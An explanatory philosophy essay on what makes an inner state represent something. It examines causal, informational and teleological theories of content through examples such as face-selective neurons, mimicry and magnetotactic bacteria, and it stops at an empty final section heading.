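# What makes an inner state represent something: input conditions, output conditions and distal causes

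## Representing, tracking and the causal chain between them

Mental representations are states inside a person or animal, such as patterns of activity in a group of neurons, that stand for something and can be correct or incorrect about it. Beliefs and perceptions are familiar examples. Neuroscientists also attribute representations to things as small as single cells, and researchers who study artificial neural networks attribute them to the networks' internal components. Theories of mental representation try to explain what would make such attributions true.

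A burst of neural firing is an ordinary physical event, and nothing in the burst itself seems to make it about a dog rather than a tree, or about anything at all. Yet some states must have meaning without an interpreter. A road sign gets its meaning roughly from people interpreting it, but interpreting a sign ordinarily involves having further mental states, which need meanings too. Explaining the meaning of mental states in the same way therefore starts a regress, as Papineau points out in *Teleosemantics* (2016).

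Attempts to explain that kind of meaning in terms a natural scientist could accept gathered pace around 1980. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* traces the current interest to a 1977 paper by Dennis Stampe, followed in 1981 by Fred Dretske's *Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, which explained content mainly through statistical relations between a state and the world. In 1984, Ruth Millikan and David Papineau explained it mainly through biological functions instead. Fodor (1984), in *Semantics, Wisconsin Style*, required a successful theory to provide a statement of the form "R represents S if and only if C", where C contains no words for meaning, belief or intention. Philosophers call the search for such a theory the naturalistic project. Schulte (2023), in *Mental Content*, also covers its rivals, including theories that derive content from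 consciousness and sceptics who doubt that mental content exists or explains anything.

### A dog, some light and a brain state

Suppose somebody looks at a dog. The dog reflects light, the light forms a pattern on the retina, and that pattern causes a brain state, B. The dog is a distal cause of B, a cause out in the world. The retinal pattern is a proximal cause, one close to B.

Suppose also that B represents that a dog is there. What B represents as being the case is its content. The content determines when B is correct, so B is correct if a dog is there and incorrect otherwise. Papineau makes the general point in terms of truth conditions, saying that a representation divides the ways the world could be into those that make it true and those that do not.

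Now suppose the light is bad and the animal across the field is a fox. The fox produces much the same pattern on the retina, and B occurs again. This is misrepresentation, a representation occurring when its content is false. The example rules out the simplest theory, that a state represents whatever causes it on a given occasion. On that theory, B would represent a fox this time, and there would be no mistake. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004), many philosophers regard the capacity for misrepresentation as essential to representing anything.

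Tracking is a different relation from representing. A state tracks something when it varies reliably with that thing because the thing is among its causes. B tracks dogs reasonably well, although foxes at dusk can also cause it. Carrying information is weaker still, since it requires only statistical dependence. R carries information about S when R's occurrence changes the probability of S (Pr(S | R) ≠ Pr(S)). *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation* (Artiga and Sebastián) gives an example. Activity in the light-sensitive cells of the eye raises the probability that the sun is out, and also that the shops are open. The shops did not cause the activity, so it carries information about them without tracking them.

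On Dretske's stricter original notion, R carries the information that S only if the probability of S given R is 1 under suitable background conditions. R therefore cannot carry the information that S when S is false, so there is no such thing as misinformation. Lowering the required probability lets R occur without S, but that alone does not make the occurrence an error. As Fodor remarks, correlations can be better or worse, but it makes no sense to speak of a miscorrelation. If B correlates imperfectly with dogs, its occurrence without a dog is an error only if something gives B the function of correlating with dogs.

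### Why tracking falls short

B tracks the dog, but it also tracks the light coming off the dog and the pattern on the retina, because the dog affects B only through them. So what B tracks does not determine which link in the causal chain B is about. The same problem arises in hearing. A bark moves the air, the eardrum and a small bone in the ear before it affects the brain, and the resulting brain state varies reliably with all of them.

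It matters which link in the causal chain a brain state B represents, because content is supposed to help explain behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia's discussion of teleological theories uses the example of people who see a chair across the room, walk over and sit on it. Their behaviour would be hard to explain if their visual states represented only light or retinal firing. Saying that B represents the link it tracks best doesn't solve the problem. Artiga and Sebastián argue that the best correlation will usually be with a link close to the brain state, rather than with a distant object such as the chair.

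Stampe suggested identifying what a state represents by looking at what causes it in normal conditions. This excludes some unwanted causes, since people don't mistake foxes for dogs in good light and at a sensible distance, and normal conditions don't include electrodes in the visual cortex. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that, however good the viewing conditions, the dog still causes B by causing a retinal pattern, so theories that rely on normal conditions alone give no reason to say that B represents the dog rather than the pattern.

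A second gap between tracking and representing is that many things track something without seeming to represent it. A tree in a seasonal climate usually adds one ring a year, so the number of rings tracks the tree's age. A person's heart rate tracks how hard they are exercising. Fodor's example is the coin in his pocket, whose diameter varies with the air temperature when his body temperature stays fixed, and with his body temperature when the air temperature does. Fodor sees no grounds for saying that the coin represents one of these temperatures and that the other is a background condition. It is more natural to say that the coin represents neither. Artiga and Sebastián argue more generally that anything with causes and effects carries information about them, and that hardly anybody wants to conclude that all such things are representations.

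People say that tree rings represent a tree's age, which is true in a harmless sense. On Fodor's account, the rings represent it only indirectly, through the interests of an observer who counts them. A tree can fail to add a ring in a bad drought, so a botanist who counts eleven rings and concludes that the tree lived eleven years may be wrong. The mistake would be the botanist's and not the tree's.

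None of this is especially controversial, even among people who think a naturalistic theory will succeed. Mann and Pain, who defend Millikan-style theories against critics, readily agree that covariance does not constitute content. The dispute is about what else to add, and how much the causal relation still contributes to content after that addition.

### Whether a state represents, and what it represents

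The two gaps correspond to two questions that are easy to confuse. One is what makes a state a representation at all, and the other is what fixes its content if it is one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls these the representational status question and the content-determination question, and notes that the debate has tended to concentrate on content.

A theory can account well for content without explaining status, that is, what makes a state a representation at all. Take the proposal that a state represents whatever it statistically depends on most strongly. Even if this gave the right answer for B, we could also apply it to the coin and get an answer, presumably a temperature. The proposal assumes that we have already separated representations from everything else. Artiga and Sebastián make this objection to purely informational theories in general, and it seems right, because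 a relation that holds almost everywhere cannot pick out the few places where representation occurs.

Most of the argument about content, in turn, concerns three problems, which the literature does not always keep apart.

The distality problem is to explain why B represents the dog and not the retinal pattern, when both are at different points in the same causal chain.

The disjunction problem arises when a state has alternative causes. Dogs cause B, and so do some distant foxes, so we need to explain why B represents that there is a dog rather than that there is a dog or a distant fox. Fodor showed how serious this problem is. B correlates better with "dog or distant fox" than with "dog", because the broader condition includes the fox cases. If a state represents what it correlates with best, B has the broader content and is true when a distant fox causes it. The same reasoning applies to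 any other apparent mistake, so whatever causes B becomes part of what B represents, and B can never be in error.

Dretske's early solution was that a learning period fixes the state's content. While someone is learning to recognise dogs, a teacher makes sure that only dogs set off the new state; if a fox sets it off later, the state is false. Fodor replies that a fox would also have set it off during the lessons if one had appeared, so the correlation the pupil acquired was with dogs or foxes all along. Dretske could add that the teacher would have corrected the pupil, but then the teacher's intentions would be fixing the content, and a naturalistic theory cannot appeal to intentions.

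In *Disjunction and Distality*, Roche and Sober distinguish the disjunction problem from the distality problem. "There is a dog or a fox" follows logically from "there is a dog" and is true at the same time, whereas the retinal pattern is a later event in the causal chain from the dog to the brain. Solving one problem need not help with the other, and Roche and Sober argue that no theory in the large class of purely probabilistic theories they examine solves both.

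The property problem arises even when everyone agrees about which object a state concerns. When a frog sees a fly and snaps at it, the frog's visual state could represent the fly as food or as something small, dark and moving. The fly has both properties at once, so choosing an earlier or later link in the causal chain does not settle which one the state represents. The answer determines what counts as an error. When an experimenter flicks a small dark pellet past the frog, the state is false if it represents food, but true if it represents something small, dark and moving.

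### Causes, uses and functions

A theory of representation can add an input condition to tracking, an output condition, or both. An input condition is a requirement on how a state comes about or what information it carries. An output condition is a requirement on how the organism uses the state, or on what the state's effects must achieve. Nicholas Shea's *Consumers need information* (2007) proposes adding an input condition to theories that had relied on outputs. Output conditions are attractive because of cases like the coin, whose diameter carries information about temperature even though nothing in the coin or its owner uses that information.

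Millikan calls the mechanism that generates a state its producer and the mechanism that acts on the state its consumer. For B, the producer is part of the visual system, and the consumer might be whatever controls walking away or holding out a hand. Producer and consumer can also be separate animals, as in Papineau's example of the vervet monkeys of Kenya, which have different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. Monkeys that hear the leopard call run into trees, those that hear the eagle call look up, and those that hear the snake call look down. On Papineau's view, the response fixes the content. The eagle call means "eagle" because looking up is the appropriate response to an eagle, and it would still mean that even if passing clouds and aeroplanes set off most of the calls.

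A theorist who favours inputs can avoid the conclusion that the call means "cloud or aeroplane or eagle" by asking which of these things the producer has the function of responding to. Theorists who favour inputs and those who favour outputs both need a standard by which a producer or a consumer can go wrong, and most of them base it on function.

On the selected-effect account, a trait's selected function is the effect that explains why natural selection kept traits of that type. The usual example is the heart, which pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise. Both effects are regular, and the noise is useful to doctors. But of the two, only pumping is the heart's function, because it kept the heart's owners alive and so explains why selection preserved hearts. Karen Neander's 1991 version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia quotes, ties the function of a body part to what parts of its type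 did for the inclusive fitness of the organism's ancestors (roughly, their success in passing on genes, including through relatives).

The account is useful here because it allows for malfunction. A diseased heart that can no longer pump still has the function of pumping, because its function depends on the history of hearts, not on what this one can do. The account therefore provides a standard that a thing can fail to meet, which plain correlation did not, and this standard does not depend on anyone's purposes. A voltmeter, by contrast, has its function only because its designers intended it to measure voltage, and a theory that explained meaning by designers' intentions would be circular. Papineau and Dretske both allow learning, as well as natural selection over evolutionary time, to confer functions, and one can extend the idea to the training of an artificial network. Explaining content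 by selected functions is called teleosemantics.

By pumping blood, hearts circulate oxygen and so help the animal survive and reproduce, and all of these effects contributed to their selection. Papineau, borrowing from Neander, defines a part's specific function as the most immediate effect biologists attribute to it when they break the larger system down into its parts. For the heart, this is pumping blood, because the lungs may be at fault if oxygen fails to circulate, but the heart has failed if the blood doesn't move. Inner states also have a chain of effects, from a muscle twitch to a meal to surviving offspring, so the same question arises about which effect is their specific function.

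Robert Cummins rejects the selected-effect account in *Neo-teleology*. He denies that a trait's function explains its presence, and thinks that supposing otherwise trivialises natural selection. He instead identifies a part's function with its contribution to some capacity of the whole system. Defenders of selected effects answer that this gives no adequate account of malfunction, which is what a theory of error most needs. Another objection comes from Donald Davidson's Swampman, an exact physical duplicate of Davidson that forms by accident in a swamp. Swampman has no history of selection, so its brain states have no selected functions and, on standard teleosemantic theories, no content, although it would talk just as Davidson did. Many people find this hard to believe. Millikan and Neander hold that their intuition is mistaken, much as it was once natural, but wrong, to think there could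 be water that was not H2O. Their position is consistent, though difficult to accept.

For the dog and the brain state, the more pressing problem is that the history of selection includes the whole causal chain from dog to light to retina, just as the present-day causal story does. If selection favoured a visual system because it responded to animals like dogs, it also favoured responding to the retinal patterns they cause, because that is how the system detects them.

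## Face-selective neurons: what statistical dependence alone picks out

The fusiform face area is a patch of cortex on the underside of the human brain that responds more strongly to faces than to most other things people see. Neuroscientists usually say that it represents faces. Here N stands for the event that a population of neurons there fires strongly. N tracks the face but, like the brain state caused by the dog, it also tracks the links in the causal chain between the two. It isn't obvious that causes and probabilities alone would pick out "there is a face" as the content of N.

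Working with probabilities alone is less artificial than it sounds, because it is close to what experimenters do. Eliasmith (2005), in *A New Perspective on Representational Problems*, describes the usual procedure. An experimenter finds a neuron with an electrode, presents a set of stimuli many times over and records the responses. This yields an estimate of Pr(response | stimulus), which we can call the forward probability because it runs from the world to the brain. The animal has the opposite task. It has the firing and must act on what is probably out there, which depends on the backward probability, Pr(stimulus | response). The two can differ a good deal, because the backward probability also depends on how common the stimulus is:

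Pr(S | N) = Pr(N | S) × Pr(S) / Pr(N)

Eliasmith thinks that neuroscientists and philosophers have relied too heavily on the forward probability. Suppose a monkey sees a face at an angle of 45 degrees, but the lighting makes a face-selective cell fire at a rate that more often goes with 50. An experimenter who reads the content off the stimulus will say 45, so the cell can never be wrong. An experimenter who infers the stimulus from the firing will say 50, so the cell is slightly wrong about the angle.

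### Dretske's requirement of certainty

Dretske's 1981 requirement of certainty is that the backward probability, Pr(face | N), must be 1 given the background conditions. The probability of a face given the background conditions alone must also be below 1, so that N does not carry information about things that were certain anyway.

The one real attraction of certainty is that it is preserved along a chain. If N guarantees an early visual state, and the early state guarantees a face, then N guarantees a face. Lower probabilities can fall with each link, so two links of 0.9 can leave a probability of little more than 0.81.

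If information of this kind fixes content, though, a state can never misrepresent. Suppose N occasionally occurs, under the same background conditions, when somebody looks at an electrical socket. Then Pr(face | N) is below 1, so N lacks the content "face" even when a face is there. Experimenters also never measure a probability of 1, as Eliasmith points out, so by Dretske's standard no neuron that anyone has recorded carries information about a stimulus.

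### From certainty to comparison

Later theorists no longer required certainty. They held that N represents the cause it depends on most strongly, even if that dependence is imperfect.

In *Neurosemantics and Categories*, Eliasmith (2005) says a neural state's referent, the thing the state is about, is the set of causes that has the highest statistical dependence with it across all stimulus conditions, such as different distances and kinds of lighting. He requires causes because some dependencies are accidental, like the one between the clock on Ottawa's Peace Tower striking twelve and his going to lunch in Montreal. He measures dependence by mutual information, which is the average number of bits by which learning about one thing reduces uncertainty about another, and is zero when the two are independent.

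On Eliasmith's account, a neuron can be in error when what its firing depends on most in the present conditions differs from what it depends on most over all conditions. Over all conditions, the firing of the blowfly's H1 neuron depends most on how fast things are moving horizontally across the visual field. But H1 also fires when several lights flash in quick succession, although nothing has moved. Its firing then depends most on the flashes, so Eliasmith counts them as its present referent. Its content is still that something is moving at a certain velocity, which is false.

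Marius Usher put the comparison more formally in *A Statistical Referential Theory of Content* (2001). On this theory, an inner state R₁ represents an item S₁ if and only if two inequalities hold:

1. Pr(R₁ | S₁) > Pr(R₁ | S₂), for every other item S₂
2. Pr(S₁ | R₁) > Pr(S₁ | R₂), for every other inner state R₂

The first inequality compares the possible causes of one state. For N, it requires that faces set N off more reliably than anything else does. The second compares inner states. A population that responded to animals of all kinds, but best to their faces, might satisfy the first inequality for faces. It would fail the second, because its firing would be a poorer sign of a face than N is. Robert Rupert's theory, as Artiga and Sebastián describe it, keeps only the first comparison and applies it only to natural kinds, which are roughly the kinds a successful science would recognise.

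These theories allow for a lot of error. Suppose that a predator is near a nervous animal in 10 of 1,000 moments, and that the animal's alarm state occurs in all 10 of them and also in a tenth of the 990 safe moments. That gives 99 false alarms and 10 correct ones. Even so, the forward probability is 1 for predators and only 0.1 for safe moments, so the state can represent a predator. Usher (2004), in *Comment on Ryder's SINBAD Neurosemantics*, points out that, in general, such mistakes needn't involve any malfunction. Brains process signals noisily, and a system that sorts things by probability will sometimes get them wrong.

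This is also why Usher sees no need for selected functions. He cites experiments by Freedman and colleagues in which monkeys learned to classify pictures of cats and dogs, and some cells in the prefrontal cortex came to respond to cats. When the task changed, the same cells came to respond to animals with long legs. Usher takes the cells to represent what they now correlate with, and argues that on a theory based on history they should still represent cats. A defender of functions could reply that the new training gave the cells a new function. Usher anticipates a similar reply, and answers that anyone who gives it is implicitly using present performance to determine what the cells represent.

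Comparing forward probabilities also does well on the disjunction problem, at least when one cause triggers N more reliably than the other. If N occurs in 74% of encounters with a face and 20% of encounters with a socket, and the two are equally common, then N occurs in 47% of encounters with either. The forward probability for a disjunction of exclusive causes is always a weighted average of the probabilities for each, so it can't exceed the higher one. The comparison therefore selects "face" over "face or socket" as what N represents, which makes N false when a socket triggers it.

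### Why the early visual state beats the face

The same averaging causes trouble when the candidates lie along a causal chain. Suppose somebody glances around a room 1,000 times and has a face in view in 500 of those glances. An early visual state, E, occurs in 80% of the glances with a face and 10% of those without. N occurs in 90% of the glances with E and 10% of those without, and a face affects N only through E. These figures are invented but not unusual.

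E occurs in 450 glances, 400 with a face and 50 without. N occurs in 460 glances, 405 of the 450 with E and 55 of the 550 without E. N occurs in 370 of the 500 glances with a face.

| | Early state E | Face |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of N, given this | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| Probability of this, given N | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Mutual information with N, in bits | 0.526 | 0.242 |

The early state wins on every measure. For the forward probability it is easy to see why. Glances with a face are a mixture of those in which E occurs and those in which it doesn't, so

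Pr(N | face) = (0.8 × 0.9) + (0.2 × 0.1) = 0.74

This is a weighted average of 0.9 and 0.1, so it could reach 0.9 only if every face produced E. A more sensitive neuron would not help, because any increase in its response to E would still affect its response to faces only through E.

For mutual information there is a general theorem, the data processing inequality. Whenever a face affects N only through E, the mutual information between N and the face, I(face; N), is at most equal to the mutual information between N and E. The difference between them is

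I(E; N) − I(face; N) = I(E; N | face)

The term on the right, 0.284 bits in the example, is the information that E and N still share once we know whether a face is present. It can't be negative, since on average learning more about something never increases our uncertainty about it. Later processing can lose information about the face, or make it easier to use, but can't create any that E lacked.

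The two quantities are equal when, once we know whether there is a face, E gives no further information about N. With only two possible early states, this requires E to match the presence of a face perfectly, unless N is independent of E. But the early visual system can be in many states. Suppose it has 1,000 possible patterns, faces produce only 300 of them, and nothing else produces those 300. If N is equally likely to follow each of the 300, and equally likely to follow each of the other 700, then N carries exactly as much information about faces as about patterns. Perceptual constancy, the stability of perception while the pattern on the retina changes, brings real visual systems somewhat closer to this. Even in the ideal case, though, the two dependences are equally strong, so a theory that assigns content by the strongest dependence does not determine whether N represents faces or patterns.

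N is a much better sign that there is a face than that any particular one of the 300 patterns has occurred. Dretske relied on this in 1981, and Roche and Sober explain his idea with a frog in *Hypotheses that Attribute False Beliefs*. A fly can produce any of several retinal states, each of which causes the same neural state. The neural state may therefore indicate a fly without indicating which retinal state caused it. But, as they say, it does indicate that one or another of those retinal states occurred. Dretske knew this, and appealed first to how specific the information was and later to functions. Any reason for excluding such disjunctions as unnatural would have to come from something other than the probabilities.

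### Excluding the rest of the nervous system

Eliasmith recognizes this difficulty. He says that a neural state probably has its highest statistical dependence with another neural state that acts on it, and that his hypothesis as first stated would therefore lead to a kind of solipsism. But he considers the problem artificial, because a theory of representation concerns how a system relates to what is outside it. He therefore adds that the referent must not fall under the computational description, his account of how neurons encode and transform signals. This rules out E as the referent, because the relation between E and N belongs to that account.

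Artiga and Sebastián, whose own example is the fusiform face area, give several reasons for rejecting the clause. Many theorists define a computation as an operation on representations. If that definition is right, we can't know whether E and N are computationally related without first knowing whether they are representations, which the theory was supposed to tell us. Eliasmith could perhaps avoid this circularity by drawing the system's boundary anatomically, since he takes the system to be the whole nervous system. But the clause would still exclude too much, because some brain states seem to represent other brain states.

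The clause would also exclude too little, because light and face-like surfaces are outside the nervous system too. This seems to me the most damaging point for face neurons. If the face affects N only through the light entering the eyes, then by the data processing inequality, N carries at least as much information about that light as about the face. So once E is excluded, the favoured content moves from inside the brain to the light, not to the face.

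Artiga and Sebastián suggest adding the notion of function, so that N could correlate best with something proximal and still have the function of representing something distal. They note that this raises a difficulty for informational theories, because if states generally correlate best with their proximal causes and generally represent distal ones, it is unclear how much the correlations contribute to content.

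### Bees, droneflies and regular mistakes

Besides the problem of distality, Artiga and Sebastián argue that the new theories allow too little error. Their example is mimicry. The dronefly *Eristalis tenax* is harmless but looks and flies much like the honeybee *Apis mellifera*, so predators leave it alone. Suppose that bees and droneflies are equally likely to produce a certain state in a predator's brain, with Pr(state | bee) = Pr(state | dronefly) = 0.6, and that 40% of these insects are bees and 60% are droneflies. Multiplying gives 0.24 for bees and 0.36 for droneflies, so 60% of the state's occurrences are responses to droneflies.

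Artiga and Sebastián think that the state represents bees and is wrong most of the time. Usher's theory can't give this result, because its first inequality requires bees to be a better trigger than droneflies, and here the two trigger the state equally well. As mimics spread, looking like a bee gives less protection, and bees might evolve to look less typical. Droneflies would then be the better trigger, and the theory would favour them.

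They add that content shouldn't depend on how common things are, because then killing some bees could change what a frog's state represents. This complaint is only partly fair. The first inequality compares forward probabilities, and killing bees doesn't change the chance that a given bee will trigger the state. The complaint works better against theories that compare backward probabilities. The example does show that the first inequality picks out whatever looks most like a bee to the predator, which need not be a bee.

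One could accept that the predator's state represents "dronefly". Rupert at one point seems willing to accept a similar result, when discussing an animal whose mate-choosing state correlates better with males of another species than with males of its own. Artiga and Sebastián reply that the behaviour would then make no sense. A predator that represented "dronefly" would be turning down harmless food. Their reply is persuasive, but it depends on what the predator does with the state and what it gains by doing so, and this is an output condition that purely statistical theories leave out. One could instead say that the state represents "bee-looking thing". That may work for a simple predator, but people can think about bees as such, and could go on doing so if they lived among droneflies and were usually mistaken.

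Requiring a single winner causes a different problem when there should be more than one. Some physically different surface colours have the same effect on the three types of cone in the human eye. A brain state that responds to two such colours should presumably represent either one or the other, but if one colour is slightly more probable, it would be the state's only content. The second inequality has the opposite defect of allowing each item only one representation. A person can both see and hear where an object is going, but if the visual state is a slightly better sign of the object's path, then on this theory the auditory state doesn't represent it. Rupert suggests accepting several contents when their success rates are roughly equal. But the bee and the dronefly also have equal rates, and Artiga and Sebastián object that probabilities alone can't distinguish a state with two contents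 from a state that is regularly wrong.

### Roche and Sober's result

This leaves open whether a more sophisticated use of probabilities would do better. Artiga and Sebastián argued plausibly that strong dependence favours proximal causes, but Roche and Sober observe that they didn't prove it. Roche and Sober do prove it for a large class of theories. They consider purely probabilistic causal theories, which choose a state's content using only a list of possible causes and the probabilities relating them to the state.

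They set each problem as a formal test. For the disjunction problem, the candidates are X, Y and "X or Y". X and Y never occur together, it isn't certain that one of them occurs, and N sometimes occurs with each:

- 1 > Pr(X or Y) > Pr(X and Y) = 0
- Pr(N and X) > 0, and Pr(N and Y) > 0

For the distality problem, the candidates are a distal cause D, an intermediate cause X and a proximal cause P, in the chain D → X → P → N. Two conditions apply:

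- Every earlier member of the chain raises the probability of every later one.
- Each intermediate link screens off what came before it from what comes after. For example, once we know whether P has occurred, learning about X makes no difference to the probability of N.

A theory passes a test if at least one assignment of probabilities meets the conditions and the theory, given that assignment, selects X and rejects the other two candidates. This is extremely easy to satisfy, because the probabilities needn't be realistic and the theory may give the wrong answer for every other assignment. Passing therefore does little to support a theory, as Roche and Sober say, but failing is enough to reject it.

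They test eight basic theories. The last two measure how much one thing confirms another by the difference it makes to the other's probability.

| Theory | N has content X if and only if | Disjunction | Distality |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | Pr(X given N) = 1 | Fails | Fails |
| T2 | Pr(N given X) = 1 | Passes | Fails |
| T3 | N raises the probability of X | Passes | Fails |
| T4 | X raises the probability of N | Passes | Fails |
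| T5 | Pr(X given N) is higher than for any rival | Fails | Passes |
| T6 | Pr(N given X) is higher than for any rival | Passes | Fails |
| T7 | N raises the probability of X by more than that of any rival | Passes | Fails |
| T8 | X raises the probability of N by more than any rival does | Passes | Fails |

T3 and T4 are equivalent, because if N makes X more probable, then X makes N more probable. That leaves seven distinct theories. T6 is Rupert's comparison without the restriction to natural kinds. It also contains the first of Usher's inequalities, and adding the second doesn't help, since a candidate that fails one requirement is still ruled out even if it meets another.

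Only T5 passes the distality test, and we can see how by moving from the room to a crowded party, where a face is in view in 900 of the 1,000 glances. If every forward probability stays the same, E now occurs in 730 glances and N in 684. E occurs in 657 of those 684 glances and a face is in view in 666, so the backward probability is 0.96 for E and 0.97 for the face. The face now has the higher backward probability because faces are more common, although the brain has not changed. E still has more mutual information with N than the face does, 0.43 bits to 0.09.

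That is a poor reason for N to represent faces. T5 would also make N's content too distal. If we ignore pictures, wherever there is a face there is a person, so Pr(person | N) can't be lower than Pr(face | N). T5 could therefore never select the face over the person, even though the person's arrival is a more distal cause of N than the face coming into view. Aizawa (1994), in *Lloyd's Dialectical Theory of Representation*, attributes the idea behind T5 to Dan Lloyd, namely that a state represents the event with the highest conditional probability given that state.

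T5 fails the disjunction test for the reason Fodor gave. If sockets sometimes set N off, N is a better sign of "face or socket" than of "face". T6 resists disjunctions because it uses forward probabilities, and the probability of N given "face or socket" is an average of its probabilities given each. But the same averaging ranks a distal cause below the proximal cause through which it works. The two comparisons fail in opposite ways, so one might hope to combine them.

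Roche and Sober consider every combination of two or more of the seven theories. Joining them with "and" gives 120 hybrids, and joining them with "or" gives another 120, but none passes both tests. In a theory joined by "and", X must satisfy every part. T5 rules out X in favor of the disjunction, and T2, T6, T7 and T8 each rule it out in favor of the proximal cause. The only combination without any of these is T1 with T3, and T1 rules out X in the disjunction test. A theory joined by "or" accepts any content that satisfies at least one part. T5 admits the disjunction and most of the others admit the proximal cause, so giving X another way to qualify doesn't exclude these wrong contents.

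### Three attempts to escape

Roche and Sober discuss three responses to this. One is to let a theory state only a sufficient condition for content or only a necessary one. If it states only sufficient conditions, it can never exclude a rival, so it fails both tests. If it states only necessary conditions, it can reach X by eliminating the other candidates on the list, but the test results don't change.

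A theory could also change the measure of dependence. Philosophers often use "correlation" to mean a conditional probability, whereas the statistician's correlation coefficient also depends on how common each thing is. A theory that chooses the cause with the highest coefficient passes the disjunction test. So does a theory that uses mutual information to select a set of alternatives, such as "face" and "no face", and then picks the member that N favours most. Both theories fail on distality, the second because of the data processing inequality.

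The response that Roche and Sober find promising uses an odder measure of confirmation. It squares the probability of X given N and subtracts the square of the prior probability of X:

Pr(X | N)² − Pr(X)²

T11, the theory that chooses the highest score, passes both tests. With the probabilities used for distality, X scores 0.393, the proximal cause 0.377 and the distal cause 0.277. With those used for disjunction, X scores 0.123 and both rivals have negative scores. So a purely probabilistic theory need not fail.

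They don't believe T11 themselves. They can't say why one should square the probabilities rather than cube them, and the theory fails under a small and reasonable change to the disjunction test. If X and Y each raise the probability of N, the disjunction always gets the higher score. This situation is ordinary, since a dog and a distant fox both tend to produce the same brain state, as do a face and a socket. T11 also does badly on the original glances around the room, where it gives the early state 0.57 and the face 0.40. The approach is therefore promising mostly because other formulas remain untried. *Greatest surprise reduction semantics* (Weissglass 2020) offers a more recent information-theoretic theory as a solution to misrepresentation and disjunction, but solving those two problems would not by itself solve distality.

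In *Hypotheses that Attribute False Beliefs*, Roche and Sober address the more modest question of what would count as evidence that a state concerns something outside the body. They compare two models of what causes a frog's neural state, one that mentions only flies and has a single adjustable parameter, and one that mentions ten retinal states and has a parameter for the effect of each. They score the models by the Akaike Information Criterion, which estimates how well a model will predict new data by taking the logarithm of its fit to the existing data and subtracting the number of parameters. If the fly model gives the data a probability of 1/10 and the retinal model gives them 9/10, the scores are about −3.3 and −10.1, so the fly model scores higher because it has far fewer parameters.

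This advantage depends on the retinal states having different effects. If all ten raise the probability of the neural state by the same amount, one parameter covers them all, and the retinal model scores better, at about −1.1. Roche and Sober think that models with unequal effects may often predict better, which would help the distal hypothesis. They present the method as a way of judging hypotheses by their predictions, and leave aside what makes the state about a fly.

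## Magnetic bacteria: steering by a cause without clearly representing it

Probabilities alone could not distinguish the face from the light it reflects, so a theory of content needs something more. Dretske came to a similar view of his own theory. In his 1986 essay *Misrepresentation*, he kept the notion of indicating, his word for carrying information with certainty, but proposed that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. He applied the proposal to an organism without neurons, a bacterium that steers by an internal magnet.

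### How the bacteria steer

Magnetotactic bacteria live in the sediments and layered waters of lakes and seas, and do best where there is little or no oxygen. Each cell makes crystals of an iron mineral, usually magnetite, inside small membranes. According to the magazine Strange Horizons, the crystals are 30 to 100 nanometres in size, large enough to stay magnetic and small enough to form a single magnetic domain, which makes them as strong as magnets of that size can be. The crystals form chains along the direction the cell swims, so the cell behaves like a self-propelled compass needle.

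The earth's magnetic field turns the cell parallel to the field lines, and the cell swims along them. Microbiological Garden's *Magnetic Bacteria* stresses that the turning is passive and that a uniform field does not draw the cell towards either pole. The cell's response to oxygen is separate and chemical.

In the Northern Hemisphere, most of these cells have the north-seeking end of the magnet in front, so they swim towards geomagnetic north. The field there slopes downwards towards the north, more steeply at higher latitudes, so a cell that follows it north swims down, usually into water or mud with less oxygen. In the Southern Hemisphere, the field slopes upwards towards the north, but most cells there have the opposite polarity and swim south, which also takes them down.

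A bar magnet breaks this connection. In the usual demonstration, an experimenter hangs a drop of diluted sediment from a glass cover slip and puts a magnet beside it. The cells collect at one edge of the drop and reverse direction when the experimenter turns the magnet round. Microbiological Garden points out that the cells are swimming, although the magnet seems to pull them. Northern cells swim towards the end of the magnet that would attract the north-seeking end of a compass needle. In open water, a magnet in the right position could lead them upwards into oxygen that kills them. A brief, strong magnetic pulse instead reverses the cell's own magnet, so that a northern cell then swims south even with no bar magnet nearby.

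Real bacteria are more complicated than the philosophical example. In some species, the oxygen level determines which way the cell swims along the field line. In one pond on Cape Cod, north-seeking and south-seeking cells live side by side, which the standard account of the magnet's function does not explain. Dretske's argument requires a simplified bacterium whose only guide to oxygen-poor water is its magnet, so the rest of this section discusses that simplified case.

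### Three candidate contents

Let M be the state the cell is in when its magnet holds it on a particular heading. If M represents anything, it might represent that the local magnetic field runs this way, that geomagnetic north is this way, or that oxygen-poor water is this way. All three are true for a northern cell in undisturbed mud, but in other situations some can be true while others are false.

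| Situation of a northern cell | Local field runs this way | Geomagnetic north is this way | Oxygen-poor water is this way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undisturbed, in its home mud | True | True | True |
| A bar magnet turns it upwards and south | True | False | False |
| Somebody moves it to the Southern Hemisphere | True | True | False |
| A pulse has reversed its own magnet | False | False | False |

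The last row matters because the local-field reading leaves some room for error, though philosophers sometimes treat it as leaving none. A cell with a reversed magnet heads against the field it would normally follow. Whether the bar magnet makes M false or merely harmful remains open.

The local field causes M, and the earth's field causes it through the local field. Oxygen-poor water, the third candidate, doesn't cause M. It lies in the direction of the field because of the way the earth's field slopes, so M carries information about the water without tracking it, much as activity in the eye carries information about whether the shops are open. The distality problem concerns links in one causal chain, so the bacterium is not a pure case of it. But the same difficulty arises, because the cell has access to the water, the more useful condition, only through the field.

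Dretske wanted a natural case of misrepresentation that didn't depend on human interpreters. Whether the bacterium is one depends on what M has the function of indicating. The magnet is presumably there because it takes cells to oxygen-poor water. If M's function is to indicate such water, M is false when a bar magnet leads the cell into oxygen. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, it is just as plausible that M's function is to indicate the direction of the field, in which case M has performed its function and the cell is in unlucky surroundings. Past selection doesn't decide between these two functions, just as it didn't decide between the dog and the retinal pattern, because M indicated the water only by indicating the field.

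Dretske accepted this result, writing that there is "no clear and unambiguous capacity for misrepresentation at this level" (quoted in Garson, *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?*). If an organism has only one route from the world to an inner state, there is no principled reason to prefer the distal content rather than the proximal. Millikan's theory does imply that the state represents oxygen-poor water, because it bases content on what the cell's response needs in order to succeed, but Dretske was trying to base content on what the state indicates.

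### Adding a second route

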